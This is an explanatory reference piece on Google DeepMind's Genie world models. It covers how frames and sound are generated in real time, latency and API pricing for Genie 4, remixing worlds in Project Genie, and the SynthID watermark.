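Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, according to Gangwar. The developer version produces stereo audio with speech, background noise and sound effects.

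Sound in an explorable world has to follow the user's actions. A film editor can add footsteps to a finished scene, but Genie 4 can't predict when the user will press W. If the character walks from leaves onto stone, the crunching should stop at the first step on stone. When the blizzard reaches the lily pond, the wind should get louder as the snow arrives and drown out the lapping water.

Users can describe the sounds they want in the starting prompt. Google DeepMind suggests naming "crisp surface sounds", such as rain on cobblestones. Its axolotl prompt includes a separate audio description of bubbling, gentle currents and a muffled underwater resonance. The saxophone prompt excludes background music except from instruments in the scene, perhaps because the model might otherwise add a soundtrack.

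Google DeepMind says characters can also speak directly to the user. The user may have to reply by typing, since the developer version does not accept live audio or video input, according to 凤凰网. Typed instructions can also direct a character's speech.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that the accuracy of real-time audio still needs work. If a user hears footsteps while the character is standing still, the sound is probably wrong, and it helps to check the picture before pressing more keys.

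## How each frame is generated as the user moves

When a user holds down W in Project Genie, they see a stream of new frames, each showing the view from slightly further forward. Fruchter told TechCrunch in *DeepMind reveals Genie 3, a world model that could be the key* (2025) that Genie 3 "has to look back at what was generated before" to determine what comes next. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) compares this process, called autoregressive generation, to how a large language model generates each new word based on the words before it.

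### The loop

Suppose the preview image shows a village lane through the character's eyes, with a red door straight ahead and a bicycle leaning on the wall to its right. The run then goes like this:

1. The model receives the preview image as the opening view, along with the text of the prompt.
2. The user presses a key, or presses nothing.
3. The model predicts the next frame from the frames so far, the keys so far and the prompt.
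4. The app displays the new frame, which also joins the history.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

The model keeps generating frames when the user presses nothing, so the world continues to change without user input. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) includes an outtake in which the player takes no action and a ghost appears in a garden.

Step 3 is the conditional probability from the start of this reference:

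p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

As before, the x terms are frames, the a terms are the user's inputs and c is the prompt. The first frame, x₁, is the opening view.

The expression covers every possible next frame, and the model picks one. That frame might show a well around the bend in the lane, or a parked van. Once the model has drawn the well, the frame showing it becomes one of the x terms, so later frames should be consistent with it. On another run from the same prompt, the model may draw the van instead.

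Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole run of n frames:

p(x₂ | x₁, a₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, c)

The model predicts each frame from all the frames it has already produced, including their mistakes, so small inaccuracies build up over a session. If a door handle is slightly smeared in one frame, the model starts from the smeared handle when it predicts the next frame and may smear it further.

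### Turning left, then right again

The user holds the left arrow key for two seconds, or 48 frames at 24 frames per second. The door and the bicycle slide off the right side of the picture while the well comes in from the left. Then the user holds the right arrow key for two seconds.

Suppose the user turns 60 degrees away from a door with a bicycle beside it, then turns back. Genie doesn't store the door or the camera's direction, so it has to rebuild the original view using only the earlier frames that show the door and the keys the user has pressed since. The door has to be the right size and at the right angle, with the bicycle on the correct side. A game engine keeps the camera's direction as a number, so it can subtract 60 degrees, add 60 degrees and draw the same stored door again.

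If a cat was walking past the door when the user turned away, it should be somewhere else when the user looks back four seconds later, so the model can't just replay the old frames in reverse. It has to put the door back where it was and move the cat, without being given a list of which things in the lane can walk.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter show three frames of a Greek temple from a Genie 3 run, taken at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building stay the same although they go in and out of view. They report that Genie 3 has a visual memory of one minute, which covers up to 1,440 frames.

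They also say that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, which seems hard to reconcile with a one-minute memory. One explanation is that each time the user looks at the door, new frames showing it are added to the history. A user who looks back every 40 seconds could keep the door in memory for much longer than a minute, although each new copy may differ slightly from the last. If the user stares into the well for 90 seconds, those frames could be lost. The model would still have the prompt, so a lane described as having a red door should still have one, but perhaps without the same scratches in the paint.

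Genie 3 learned general knowledge, such as how doors hinge and how cats walk, from its training data before the session began. The session's history provides specific details, such as the colour of a particular door. TechCrunch conflates these two kinds of memory when it reports that Genie 3 "teaches itself how the world works" by remembering what it has generated. Google has published nothing to suggest that Genie 3 keeps learning while someone plays.

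### The 3D world that isn't there

Rivas and colleagues explained at launch that Genie 3 generates the path ahead in real time as the user moves. The area around a bend in a lane is therefore not generated until the user walks there. People often mistakenly think that Genie builds a complete 3D world before letting the user in, because the app makes them wait for a moment after they click Next, as a game does while it loads a level.

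Genie 3 keeps the temple's trees in place without a separate 3D map. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call the model's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it arose from training without anyone designing it in.

The worlds look three-dimensional because ordinary video is full of clues about depth. From a train window, for example, a fence rushes past while the hills behind it barely move. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) found that the first Genie had learned this effect, called parallax, from videos of side-scrolling games. When the researchers gave it a still landscape and pressed one of its movement buttons, the foreground shifted most, the middle distance less and the background only slightly.

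Genie may well represent depth internally, spread across the numbers in its neural network, but it has no explicit 3D model that a program could open, measure or save.

Genie 3's video is interactive because the next frame depends on a key the user has just pressed. The news article *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* comes close to this when it describes Genie 3 as rendering a very long video so quickly that it "appears interactive", though "appears" slightly understates the interactivity.

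### Why a growing history is a problem

The number of earlier frames Genie 3 has to take into account grows from one at the second frame to 240 after ten seconds and 1,440 after a minute. The time available to generate each frame stays the same (see "720p at 24 frames per second").

If a model compared every part of the new frame with every part of every earlier frame, the computation per frame would grow in proportion to the number of earlier frames. The total for a session would grow with roughly the square of its length, so a two-minute run would need about four times as much computation as a one-minute run. A limit on memory stops this growth, which may be partly why Genie 3 has one.

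Genie also can't generate the next few seconds in advance, because what comes next depends on which way the user turns. A conventional video generator has neither problem, because it can work on the whole clip at once, adjust the beginning to suit the end, and take several minutes to finish.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that real-time control took "significant technical breakthroughs", but don't describe them. Only the first Genie model's inner workings have been explained in any detail.

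### Inside the first Genie

Bruce and colleagues trained the first Genie on videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. They began with 55 million 16-second clips and filtered them down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. The videos were low-resolution, at 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames per second. The finished model had 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training.

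Internet videos rarely record which buttons the player pressed. Without that information, a model can learn what tends to happen in a game but not what the player controls. The researchers addressed this with a **latent action model**, which works out a set of actions by itself.

The first half of the latent action model takes the frames so far and the next frame, and must summarize the change between them as one of only eight codes. The second half takes the earlier frames and the code, and must reconstruct the next frame. Because eight codes are far too few to describe a whole picture, the code is most useful when it captures what the earlier frames can't reveal, such as whether the character jumped or ran to the right.

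After training, the researchers discarded nearly all of this component and kept the eight codes as buttons for a human player. The codes had no labels, so a new player had to try each one to find out what it did. Their meanings stayed the same from one world to the next, and Bruce and colleagues compare the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The second component, the **video tokenizer**, compresses the frames by replacing small patches of the picture with tokens, which are codes from a list of 1,024. The rest of the system then has much less to predict than it would with raw pixels. The tokenizer can also turn tokens back into a picture.

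The **dynamics model**, which accounts for 10.1 billion of the parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the earlier frames and the chosen action. The new frame's tokens all start out blank, and the model fills them in over 25 rounds. The tokenizer then converts them into a picture, the player chooses another action and the process repeats.

Bruce and colleagues also measured whether the choice of action affected the generated video. They generated clips using the actions that the latent action model had inferred from a real video, then again using random actions, and compared both with the real video. If the clips made with random actions match it much less closely, the actions are influencing what the model generates.

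This test led the researchers to reject a design that made slightly better video. When the latent action model learned from tokens instead of the original pixels, the platform-game footage scored a little better for quality (38.8 against 40.1, where lower is better). But the gap between inferred and random actions shrank from 1.91 to 1.33, so the player had less control. The researchers suspected that compressing the video into tokens had lost some information about movement.

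*Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) presents GenieRedux, an open reimplementation that follows the original three-part design. A variant called GenieRedux-G feeds the real button presses straight into the dynamics model, so the system doesn't have to guess them.

The first Genie also reduced the computation needed to process earlier frames by alternating between two kinds of network layer. One compared all the patches within a single frame, and the other compared each patch only with those at the same position in earlier frames. The largest part of the computation therefore grew in proportion to the number of frames rather than to its square.

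A turning camera is awkward for this arrangement because the red door moves to a different part of the picture in every frame. Information about the door would have to pass through both kinds of layer to get from its old position to its new one.

The first Genie would have failed the test in the village lane. Its memory held only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, so the door would have dropped out of memory before the user finished a two-second turn to the left. It also ran at about one frame per second, so that turn would have taken around 20 seconds to generate.

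### What Genie 2 and Genie 3 changed

| | Genie 1, February 2024 | Genie 2, December 2024 | Genie 3, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image | Image | Text |
| Controls | Eight learned actions | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation controls and typed events |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only in a lower-quality version | 24 frames per second |
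| Memory or consistency | 16 frames of memory | Consistent for up to a minute | Visual memory of up to a minute |

The resolution for Genie 2 comes from Engadget, and the other figures come from Google DeepMind's publications. The last row is easy to misread, because a world can look consistent for a minute even if the model can't recall something from a minute ago. Most of the Genie 2 examples lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

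Genie 2 moved from side-scrolling games to 3D scenes and replaced the eight unlabelled buttons with ordinary keys. The model had to infer what the keys should control. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of a robot in a wood, where the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees or clouds.

Genie 2 also made its frames differently. It is a latent diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a compressed version of the next frame remains. A decoder then turns this into a picture.

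To make the controls more reliable, the researchers used a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the model makes one prediction with the user's action and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. If the robot leans slightly left in the prediction with the left key, guidance makes it lean further.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter confirm that Genie 3 generates each frame from the history, the world description and the user's actions, but they don't give its size, training data or architecture. It may still use diffusion, as Genie 2 did, but Google hasn't said so. It is also unknown whether Genie 3 learned its controls from recorded key presses or from latent actions like those in the original 2024 Genie, and how it stores its minute of history.

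### How a model can reach real-time speed

Genie 2 offers one clue to how Project Genie generates frames as the user moves. Parker-Holder and colleagues made their published Genie 2 examples with the full model, which was too slow to play live. They also had a distilled version that ran in real time at somewhat lower quality.

Distillation means training a fast model to imitate a slow one. With diffusion models, the usual aim is to cut the number of steps. The slow model might need dozens of steps to turn noise into a picture of the lane, while the fast one learns to produce a similar picture in a handful. Fewer steps leave less opportunity to refine details such as the spokes of the bicycle, which is consistent with the drop in quality that Google DeepMind reported.

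Matrix-Game 2.0 is a useful comparison because it is a real-time system with a fuller published account. The Chinese company Skywork AI released this world model in August 2025 with its weights and a technical report. It runs at about 25 frames per second. Skywork trained it on roughly 1,200 hours of footage from Unreal Engine and Grand Theft Auto V, with the matching keyboard and mouse actions, so it didn't have to infer the actions from video.

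Matrix-Game 2.0 is also a diffusion model, and Skywork distilled it to work in a few steps. During distillation, the fast model continues from frames it generated itself, so it is trained on the same kind of slightly flawed frames it must continue from when someone plays. To save time, it stores its calculations for recent frames and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. This limits the computation for each frame, but places the user left long ago drop out of the history.

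This is Skywork's design, and Google hasn't said whether Genie 3 uses any of the same methods.

### What the Gemini models add in Genie 4

Genie 4 still generates the world as the user moves, but with help from Gemini Omni and a Gemini planner. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how Omni grounds the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour. Genie 4 may be built from Omni, trained with its help, or run alongside it. Gangwar's statement that Genie 4 "builds on" Gemini Omni doesn't settle the question.

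As Gemini 3.8 Flash plans and revises an event, the single prompt c in the formula becomes a series of instructions that can change from moment to moment.

*拉爆游戏引擎？*, an analysis from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, shows why generating each frame as the user moves is difficult. It describes a demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon guides a simulated humanoid robot through a board game. After the robot picks up a piece, a new text caption specifies where to put it down. The caption has to affect the arm and that piece without disturbing the rest of the board, and the robot must still be holding the piece. Genie 4 can't regenerate earlier frames to suit the new instruction.

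Leiphone considers two ways a model might do this. It could keep the state of the board implicitly in its visual history, as a purely frame-by-frame system would. Or it could keep a separate record of the pieces and what has happened to them, which would be a partial return to the object list in a game engine. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed which approach Genie 4 takes, how the captions enter the network or how the models coordinate their work.

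Timing is another difficulty, because Genie 4 has to keep the picture moving while Gemini analyses the scene. In Leiphone's example, a motorcycle is approaching a red light and Gemini sends an instruction to slow down, but the motorcycle may already be in the junction when the instruction arrives. Leiphone suggests labelling each instruction with the moment it refers to, so that the system can discard it if it comes too late. Google hasn't said how Genie 4 deals with the problem.

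Leiphone's most serious worry is that the two models could confirm each other's mistakes. Suppose Gemini generates a caption describing a robot arm pipetting liquid into a particular well of a lab plate. Genie 4 may draw a successful transfer because the caption describes one, even if the pipette was off target. Gemini then detects liquid in the well and moves on to the next step.

One way to check for this is to run the scene twice from the same starting point, once with the pipette over the well and once with it clearly to one side. If the liquid ends up in the well both times, the caption determined where it went, regardless of the pipette's position.

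Leiphone goes further and argues that an AI agent can't learn real physical limits in such a simulation without an independent physics engine. That claim is too strong, because Genie 4 may have learned from video that a badly aimed pipette misses, and Leiphone reports no test in which it got this wrong. But the risk is real for anyone who trains robots this way, because a robot could learn from such a mistake that aiming doesn't matter. In Project Genie, the same mistake would spoil a scene.

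## 720p at 24 frames per second: data, delay and cost

Project Genie launched in January 2026 with Genie 3 video at 720p and 24 frames per second, which Harper described as a cap. Kárník (2026) reports in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, a Czech news item, that the developer version of Genie 4 has the same resolution and frame rate. Resolution is the size of each picture, and neither figure measures how quickly the world responds to a key press.

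### Pixels, frames and data

A 720p frame from Genie 3 or Genie 4 is 1,280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 in total. That is 64 times as many as in a frame from the first Genie, which was 160 by 90 pixels, or 14,400 in total.

At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. A 60-second session has 1,440 frames, or about 1.3 billion pixels. A three-minute session, the Genie 3 limit since November, has 4,320 frames.

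Uncompressed, each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so a 720p frame takes about 2.8 megabytes and a second of video takes about 66 megabytes. Sending this to a browser would require about 530 megabits per second, so Google has to compress the video, which can blur it. Google's help page for the Genie 3 app also warns that streaming quality may fall when its servers are busy. If the leaves on a tree look smeared, the cause may therefore be the streaming rather than the world Genie 3 generated.

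Whitwam described the launch version as running at "around" 24 frames per second. If one frame takes 60 milliseconds instead of 42, the previous frame stays on screen longer and the user sees a slight hitch. An app can hide this by keeping a few finished frames in reserve, but each one adds 42 milliseconds before the user sees the effect of pressing a key.

### Film and game frame rates

Cinema films also run at 24 frames per second. The software company remio gives 30 frames per second as the minimum for games and 60 as the target, which leaves 33 and 17 milliseconds to produce each frame.

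The same frame rate can look smooth in a film and jerky in a game. A film crew chooses how fast the camera turns, and each frame records a little motion blur that softens the jump to the next. In Project Genie, the user controls the camera. If they turn 180 degrees in half a second to look behind them, the turn takes 12 frames at 24 frames per second, and the view jumps 15 degrees each time. At 60 frames per second, it would take 30 frames, with jumps of 6 degrees. The difference is much harder to see when the camera moves slowly, as in a glide over a lily pond.

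Google DeepMind's prompt for the ski run includes "natural motion blur", which may help for the same reason it helps in film. Blur can't do much about the monitor's refresh rate, though. Many monitors refresh 60 times a second, which isn't a multiple of 24, so some frames stay on screen for two refreshes and others for three. The motion can look slightly uneven even if every frame arrives on time.

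Thomas Smith of Fast Company criticised the limit of 24 frames per second, according to *Project Genie (website)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. remio argues that Google can't easily raise the limit, and that moving to 1080p or 60 frames per second would "exponentially increase the latency". The first claim is plausible, but the second is exaggerated. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and 60 frames per second is 2.5 times as many as 24, so making both changes would mean about 5.6 times as many pixels per second. The computation could grow faster than that if the model compares every part of a frame with every other part, but still not exponentially.

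### Why smooth video can still respond late

Frame rate is how often a new picture arrives. Latency is the delay before the viewer sees something happen, which in Project Genie is the time between a key press and its visible effect. Video can be smooth and still have high latency, as when a live football broadcast shows a goal several seconds after it happened.

When the user presses W, the key press travels to a data centre and waits for the model to start its next frame. The model generates the frame, and the server compresses it and sends it back. The browser then decodes and displays it. Meanwhile, earlier frames keep arriving every 42 milliseconds, so the picture moves smoothly but doesn't yet reflect the key press.

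凤凰网 reports that the developer version of Genie 4 responds in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a low-latency network, citing the website Unite.AI, which cites Google's implementation guide. At 24 frames per second, that is about 5 to 12 frames. Generating a single frame in 42 milliseconds accounts for only a small part of the delay.

The delay matters little at an ordinary walking pace, because the character covers only 30 to 70 centimetres before responding. In another Google DeepMind prompt, the user rides a dragon at 140 kilometres per hour. The dragon would travel about 8 to 19 metres before it began to turn, so a user who waits until the castle wall is close will probably hit it.

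Latency also delays the response when the user releases a key. A camera turning at 30 degrees per second will turn another 6 to 15 degrees before it stops. Releasing the key early, or tapping it and waiting, should work better than holding it until the view looks right. Users who keep correcting before the first correction appears may swing the view from side to side.

Typed changes take even longer. A live edit in the developer version reportedly takes one to two seconds, or 24 to 48 frames, during which the old scene continues. A skier travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover 14 to 28 metres in that time, so a user who wants a fallen tree across the course needs to ask for it well in advance.

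A higher frame rate wouldn't necessarily fix these problems. Some software makes video look smoother by inserting an extra frame between two real ones, but it has to wait for the second real frame, which makes the controls respond more slowly.

### Distance from the data centre

According to 凤凰网, Genie 4's controls become noticeably sluggish when the network round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds, or 3.6 frames. The round trip is the time a signal takes to reach the server and return, excluding generation time.

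Distance alone can use up much of that allowance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a server through 15,000 kilometres of cable each way takes at least 150 milliseconds. Real connections are slower because the signal also passes through routers and rarely takes the shortest route.

According to 凤凰网, only US data centres serve the developer version because of the 150-millisecond threshold. This works well for developers whose players are in or near the United States, but it lengthens the delay for everyone else. A player in Australia or India may have sluggish controls even with very fast broadband, because extra bandwidth doesn't reduce the time signals take to travel to the US and back.

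These figures may not apply to Project Genie itself. Google doesn't publish the app's delay, and the app may use different servers from the developer version. A user can roughly measure the delay by filming the keyboard and screen together with a phone. If the phone records at 60 frames per second, each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds, so if the character moves 18 frames after the key goes down, the delay is 0.3 seconds.

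### What a minute of Genie 4 costs a developer

Developers who call Genie 4 through the Gemini API pay for what it generates. Kárník points out that Google's 19 November announcement doesn't give prices. The prices below come from 凤凰网, which attributes them to Google's official price list, so developers should check that list before setting a budget.

Google charges by the token, here a unit for measuring a model's input and output. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, and a million tokens of video with stereo sound cost $17.50. The calculation for one second is:

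240 tokens × 24 frames = 5,760 tokens

5,760 ÷ 1,000,000 × $17.50 = $0.1008

Longer runs cost proportionally more:

| Length | Frames | Tokens | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 24 | 5,760 | $0.10 |
| 45 seconds | 1,080 | 259,200 | $4.54 |
| 60 seconds | 1,440 | 345,600 | $6.05 |
| 90 seconds | 2,160 | 518,400 | $9.07 |
| 120 seconds | 2,880 | 691,200 | $12.10 |

The description of the world adds almost nothing to the cost. Text and reference images cost $1.50 per million tokens, so a long prompt of 300 tokens costs less than a twentieth of a cent. A single frame costs about nine times as much. Shortening a prompt may make it clearer but saves very little money.

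Genie 4's price per token isn't unusual. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists text from Gemini 4 Neon, a general-purpose Google model, at $15 per million tokens. Genie 4 is expensive because it generates so many tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, one minute of its output is equivalent to about 260,000 words of text, longer than most novels.

Ordinary AI video is a closer comparison. gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026) gives a price of $0.07 per second at 720p for Google's Omni model, which makes clips the viewer can't control. Genie 4 costs about 44% more per second. The gap may be wider in practice, because Omni users can make cheap low-resolution drafts and pay for full quality only once they like the result. Genie 4 users can't approve a draft first, because the model generates the world while they are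 in it.

A developer can also pay for video that nobody watches. 凤凰网 reports that closing the web page or losing the connection doesn't immediately stop the server, which keeps generating billable video until the developer's program calls complete() or cancel(). A player who leaves after 20 seconds has used about $2 of video, but the developer will be billed $12.10 if the program doesn't cancel the session and it runs to the 120-second limit.

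### Does the price explain the session limits?

Project Genie's subscribers don't pay these API rates, but at those rates the top Ultra plan's $200 monthly fee would buy about 33 minutes of Genie 4. A subscriber could use that up in a weekend. The API price may be well above or below what a minute costs Google to generate, so this comparison doesn't show whether Google loses money on heavy users.

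Fruchter's remark about dedicated chips is better evidence than the price for why Genie 3 sessions were originally limited to 60 seconds. One chip can serve at most 60 one-minute sessions in an hour, or 20 three-minute sessions. Fruchter also gave a reason unrelated to cost in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, saying that longer sessions would add less and less to what Google learned from the test because the worlds were still somewhat limited in how much they moved and responded.

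Google tripled the session length limit for Genie 3 in November. The reason isn't clear from the change alone. Google may have found more chips, made the model cheaper to run or decided that longer sessions were now worth testing.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the 120-second limit in the Genie 4 API. Developers pay by the second, so longer sessions would bring Google more revenue. The limit could still make sense if chips are scarce or if Google charges less than the video costs to produce. Google may also not want to sell footage that has become less coherent, since its documentation reportedly describes the first 45 to 90 seconds of a run as the most coherent. 凤凰网 reports no official reason for the limit.

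### Limits on format and use

The API also has a fixed widescreen aspect ratio of 16:9, but developers using Google's ordinary video model can choose upright 9:16 video, according to its guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*.

A whole Genie 4 frame fills less than a third of an upright 9:16 phone screen. Cropping the frame to fit leaves a strip 405 pixels wide, so the developer pays for the full 1,280-pixel width and discards more than two-thirds of the picture. A wider format is easier to imitate, using black bars. One of Google DeepMind's prompts, for a couple on a motorcycle near Hong Kong, asks for a panoramic composition "framed by solid black bars". The bars are part of the generated frame, so they don't reduce its cost.

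Developers can't change the frame rate either. If they could, 12 frames per second might be enough for a slow tour of a building, while a racing game might run at 60. At 240 tokens per frame, the slower rate would halve the price to about $3 a minute, and the faster one would raise it to about $15.

Once a Genie 4 session ends, nobody can re-enter it, and the developer can only start a new one. This is unusual for the Interactions API, the part of the Gemini API that developers use to call Genie 4. Google can store the history of a text conversation on its server, and a developer can resume the conversation later by supplying its ID.

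The number of simultaneous players is also limited. According to 凤凰网, there is no free tier, and the three paid tiers allow 2, 5 and 10 sessions at once, with daily limits of 50, 250 and 1,000 requests. If each request starts one session and every session runs for the full 120 seconds, video would cost at most about $605 a day on the lowest tier and $12,096 on the highest. These limits are high enough for a prototype or a small robotics experiment, but not for a game with a large audience.

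## World remixing: changing an existing world and saving the result

In a remix, the user keeps the parts of an existing world's prompt that worked and changes the rest. Video Games Chronicle's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* gives the art style and the characters as examples of what a user might change. (Google Photos has an unrelated feature, also called Remix, that Google offers for turning photographs into sketches or comic-book art.)

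### The procedure at launch

The launch version worked like this:

1. The user picked a curated world from the gallery, or clicked the randomizer icon for a surprise.
2. The user opened the world's prompt and added to it or changed it.
3. The app made a new preview image, which the user could correct.
4. The user entered the new world and explored it like any other.

Users can also remix their own worlds. When a run ends in the Genie 3 version, they can choose "Reuse your prompts", which starts a new creation with the same text, or "Revisit the world", which generates the world again. Reusing the prompts is better for a remix because the user wants to change something first.

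Changing the character can also require changing the environment text. For example, if a user replaces the walking cardboard box from Google Labs with a clockwork mouse, the environment text will still describe a sharp shadow "beneath the central box". Unless the user edits that phrase, an unwanted box may appear on the workbench with the mouse.

### Reasons to remix, and when not to

The main advantage of remixing is that someone has already tried the prompt. Users can see what a gallery world looks like before reusing its prompt, whereas a new prompt may take several attempts. Learn Prompting's *Google Just Unveiled AI-Generated Worlds* (2026) similarly describes remixing as a way to refine a world while keeping the elements that work. A ready-made prompt also saves typing when the app is busy and there is little time to create a world.

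The disadvantage of remixing is that the user inherits instructions written for a different purpose. Google DeepMind's stained-glass prompt, for example, rules out real grass and real water. Someone who wants the same valley as an ordinary meadow would have to find and delete those restrictions, and writing a new prompt might be quicker.

Users also don't need a remix to change a world they haven't entered yet, because they can edit it at the preview stage. Chandler Kilpatrick, who wrote the Learn Prompting article, made a world for flying around Chicago in a blizzard and changed the weather several times in the preview.

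### What a remix preserves

Remixing a world carries over its prompt but not the state of the previous session. Project Genie has no equivalent of a saved game, which would record where the player stood and which doors were open.

In one of the Google Labs samples, the user steers a blue orb that leaves a trail of paint across an empty space. If the user paints a large spiral and then remixes the world with a red orb, the new space should be empty again, because the spiral existed only in the frames of the first session and the new session starts without them.

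The layout can also change. In another sample, a manor house, new rooms keep appearing as the user walks through the doorways. The prompt specified neither a staircase nor a conservatory, so a remix might have a conservatory where the first run had a staircase. Whitwam noted at launch that even with an unchanged prompt, the results "will be a little different each time".

Text a user typed as a live edit probably doesn't carry over, since it wasn't part of the starting prompt. A user who wants to keep a snowstorm from an earlier session can write it into the environment text.

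### Does the source image carry over?

Google's published descriptions don't make clear whether a remix reuses the pictures the first user supplied. Rivas and colleagues wrote of "building on top of their prompts", and Google's help page also mentions only prompts. In both places, "prompts" could mean everything the first user supplied, including pictures.

Whether a remix carries over the original image or only the text matters most for worlds that began with a photograph. In one Google Labs sample, the user explores Yosemite from an old landscape photo. A remix of that world should keep the same cliffs and trees in the opening view if the photo carries over, but the new preview may show a generic valley if only the text does.

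A remix based on the text alone would lose corrections made in the image editor. If a user turned the lily pond's flowers white without changing the text, the remix would make them pink again.

Users can check whether the app reuses the image by starting a remix, leaving the text unchanged and looking at the preview. If the preview still shows a detail that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a crooked branch in one corner, the app has probably reused the image. Users who need a particular picture can keep their own copy and upload it again.

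### An illustrative remix: the lily pond in winter

Suppose a user wants to keep the rowboat's pond but make it winter and replace the boat with a fox. Google hasn't published results for this invented example.

Adding "in winter" to the old environment text would leave it full of contradictions, because the text also asks for green lily pads, pink flowers and warm sunlight. A cleaner version would be:

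Environment: "A direct top-down aerial view of a frozen pond. Dark emerald and navy water shows through clear ice. Brown lily pads lie frozen around the open middle, in pale, dappled sunlight."

Character: "A red fox with a thick winter coat stands still in the centre of the ice. It walks carefully and slips a little when it turns."

The user has to write the sentence about standing still again for the fox, because the original was in the rowboat's character text. The boat's position in the middle of the pond was also in that text.

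| Part of the world | What should stay | What may drift |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The view from straight above | Its height, since a fox is smaller than a rowboat |
| Water | The dark green and blue | How much of the colour shows through the ice |
| Lily pads | A border around the open middle | Their number, size and position |
| Light | The dappled pattern | The direction and length of the shadows |

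The boat and the flowers should be gone. If an empty rowboat appears in the preview, the app may have carried over the old picture, and the user can remove the boat before entering.

Some drift would be harmless. Someone exploring the ice probably won't care if one lily pad has moved. But if pads have filled the middle of the pond, the fox has less room to walk and the preview needs correcting.

### When a live edit works better

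A live edit changes the current session, so it suits a user who wants to watch the pond freeze around the boat. The boat stays where it is, and the session's remaining time keeps counting down. A remix starts a new session with the full time limit and the pond already frozen, and the user can inspect the ice in the preview before the session begins.

Remixing is the safer way to replace the character. The remixed world starts with the fox in place, whereas a live edit would have to remove the boat the user is steering and transfer the controls to a newly added animal. Live editing is better for trying out an idea, such as a change in the light, that may not be worth saving as a separate world.

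### From curated worlds to a community gallery

Reports from January differ on whose worlds users could remix. Thurrott's *Google’s Project Genie Can Generate Photorealistic Worlds You Can Explore* reported that subscribers could remix "worlds created by other users". In Google's account, Rivas and colleagues mentioned only curated worlds, which Whitwam described as pre-built by Google. Google's account is the better guide to the launch version.

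Sharing between users seems to have followed within a few months. In May 2026, Google's *Explore our latest AI products and features* invited people to share generated worlds so that others could "watch a video preview, explore, or remix them". The entry doesn't name Project Genie, but its description fits. By October, Google described the gallery as a place to see worlds that Project Genie users had made.

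The video preview is a recording, so everyone sees the same footage. Exploring the world gives a visitor a new run, which may lead somewhere the original creator never saw. Remixing also changes what the world is made from.

The November update added what AlternativeTo calls a "community gallery", where users can publish their worlds. The gallery arrived together with Genie 4, so it helps to check which model a published world was made for. A prompt written for Genie 3 may not specify sound or viewpoint, so someone remixing it with Genie 4 may want to add both. A Genie 4 prompt built around a conversation would produce a world without voices in Genie 3.

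### Remixing through the agent

Since November, users have also been able to change a world by talking to the Project Genie agent. The main benefit is that users can ask for a result without working out which sentences of the old prompt conflict with it. For example, "Make it winter" could be enough, if the agent also removes the pink flowers.

The agent can change a world's structure, soundtrack or rules. On the frozen pond, a structural change might add a stream leading to a mill. A soundtrack change, which would need Genie 4, might replace the wind with a slow cello.

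Rules are harder to enforce. Suppose the user wants the ice to break after the fox has crossed it three times. Google hasn't described a separate system for counting the crossings. Without one, the rule has to reach the model as an instruction, and other influences on the next frame could outweigh it.

This suggests asking for rules that depend only on what is visible in the latest frames. "The ice cracks wherever the fox steps" should be fairly easy, because those frames show each step. "The ice breaks on the third crossing" requires the model to keep count, and the ice might break on the second crossing or never. A user can test a rule by trying to violate it. If the fox stamps on the ice and nothing cracks, the agent has changed the description of the world, but the model isn't following it.

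### Saving the result

Users can download a video of a run, which shows the route they took. A viewer can't turn the camera or open a door that the user walked past. There is also no 3D model of the pond to export to a game engine or 3D printer.

A game designer, for example, could still show the video to a colleague as a moving sketch or use it to compare a remix with the original. The video also preserves details that another run may not reproduce, so it makes sense to download a good run before generating the world again.

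For anyone who hopes to return to a world, it helps to keep a separate record of the environment and character texts, any uploaded picture, the viewpoint, the model name, and any live edits with their approximate times. This record won't restore the same world, but it gives the next attempt the best chance of resembling it.

Google may eventually close the prototype. In the May 2024 version of its terms, Google promises that if it stops offering a service, it will give users reasonable notice by email, except in urgent cases, and a chance to export their content, subject to the law and its policies. For now, Google asks Project Genie users who want a copy of their data to request it by email.

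### The SynthID watermark

Google DeepMind says all video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). SynthID is a digital watermark that people can't see or hear but suitable software can detect. Google says the watermark gives details about an image's origin when describing the separate Photos feature.

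SynthID is meant to help people recognise AI-generated material after it has left the app. If someone posts a video of the Golden Gate Bridge under water without saying where it came from, viewers can't rely on a visible label, but a SynthID check could identify the footage as made with Google's AI.

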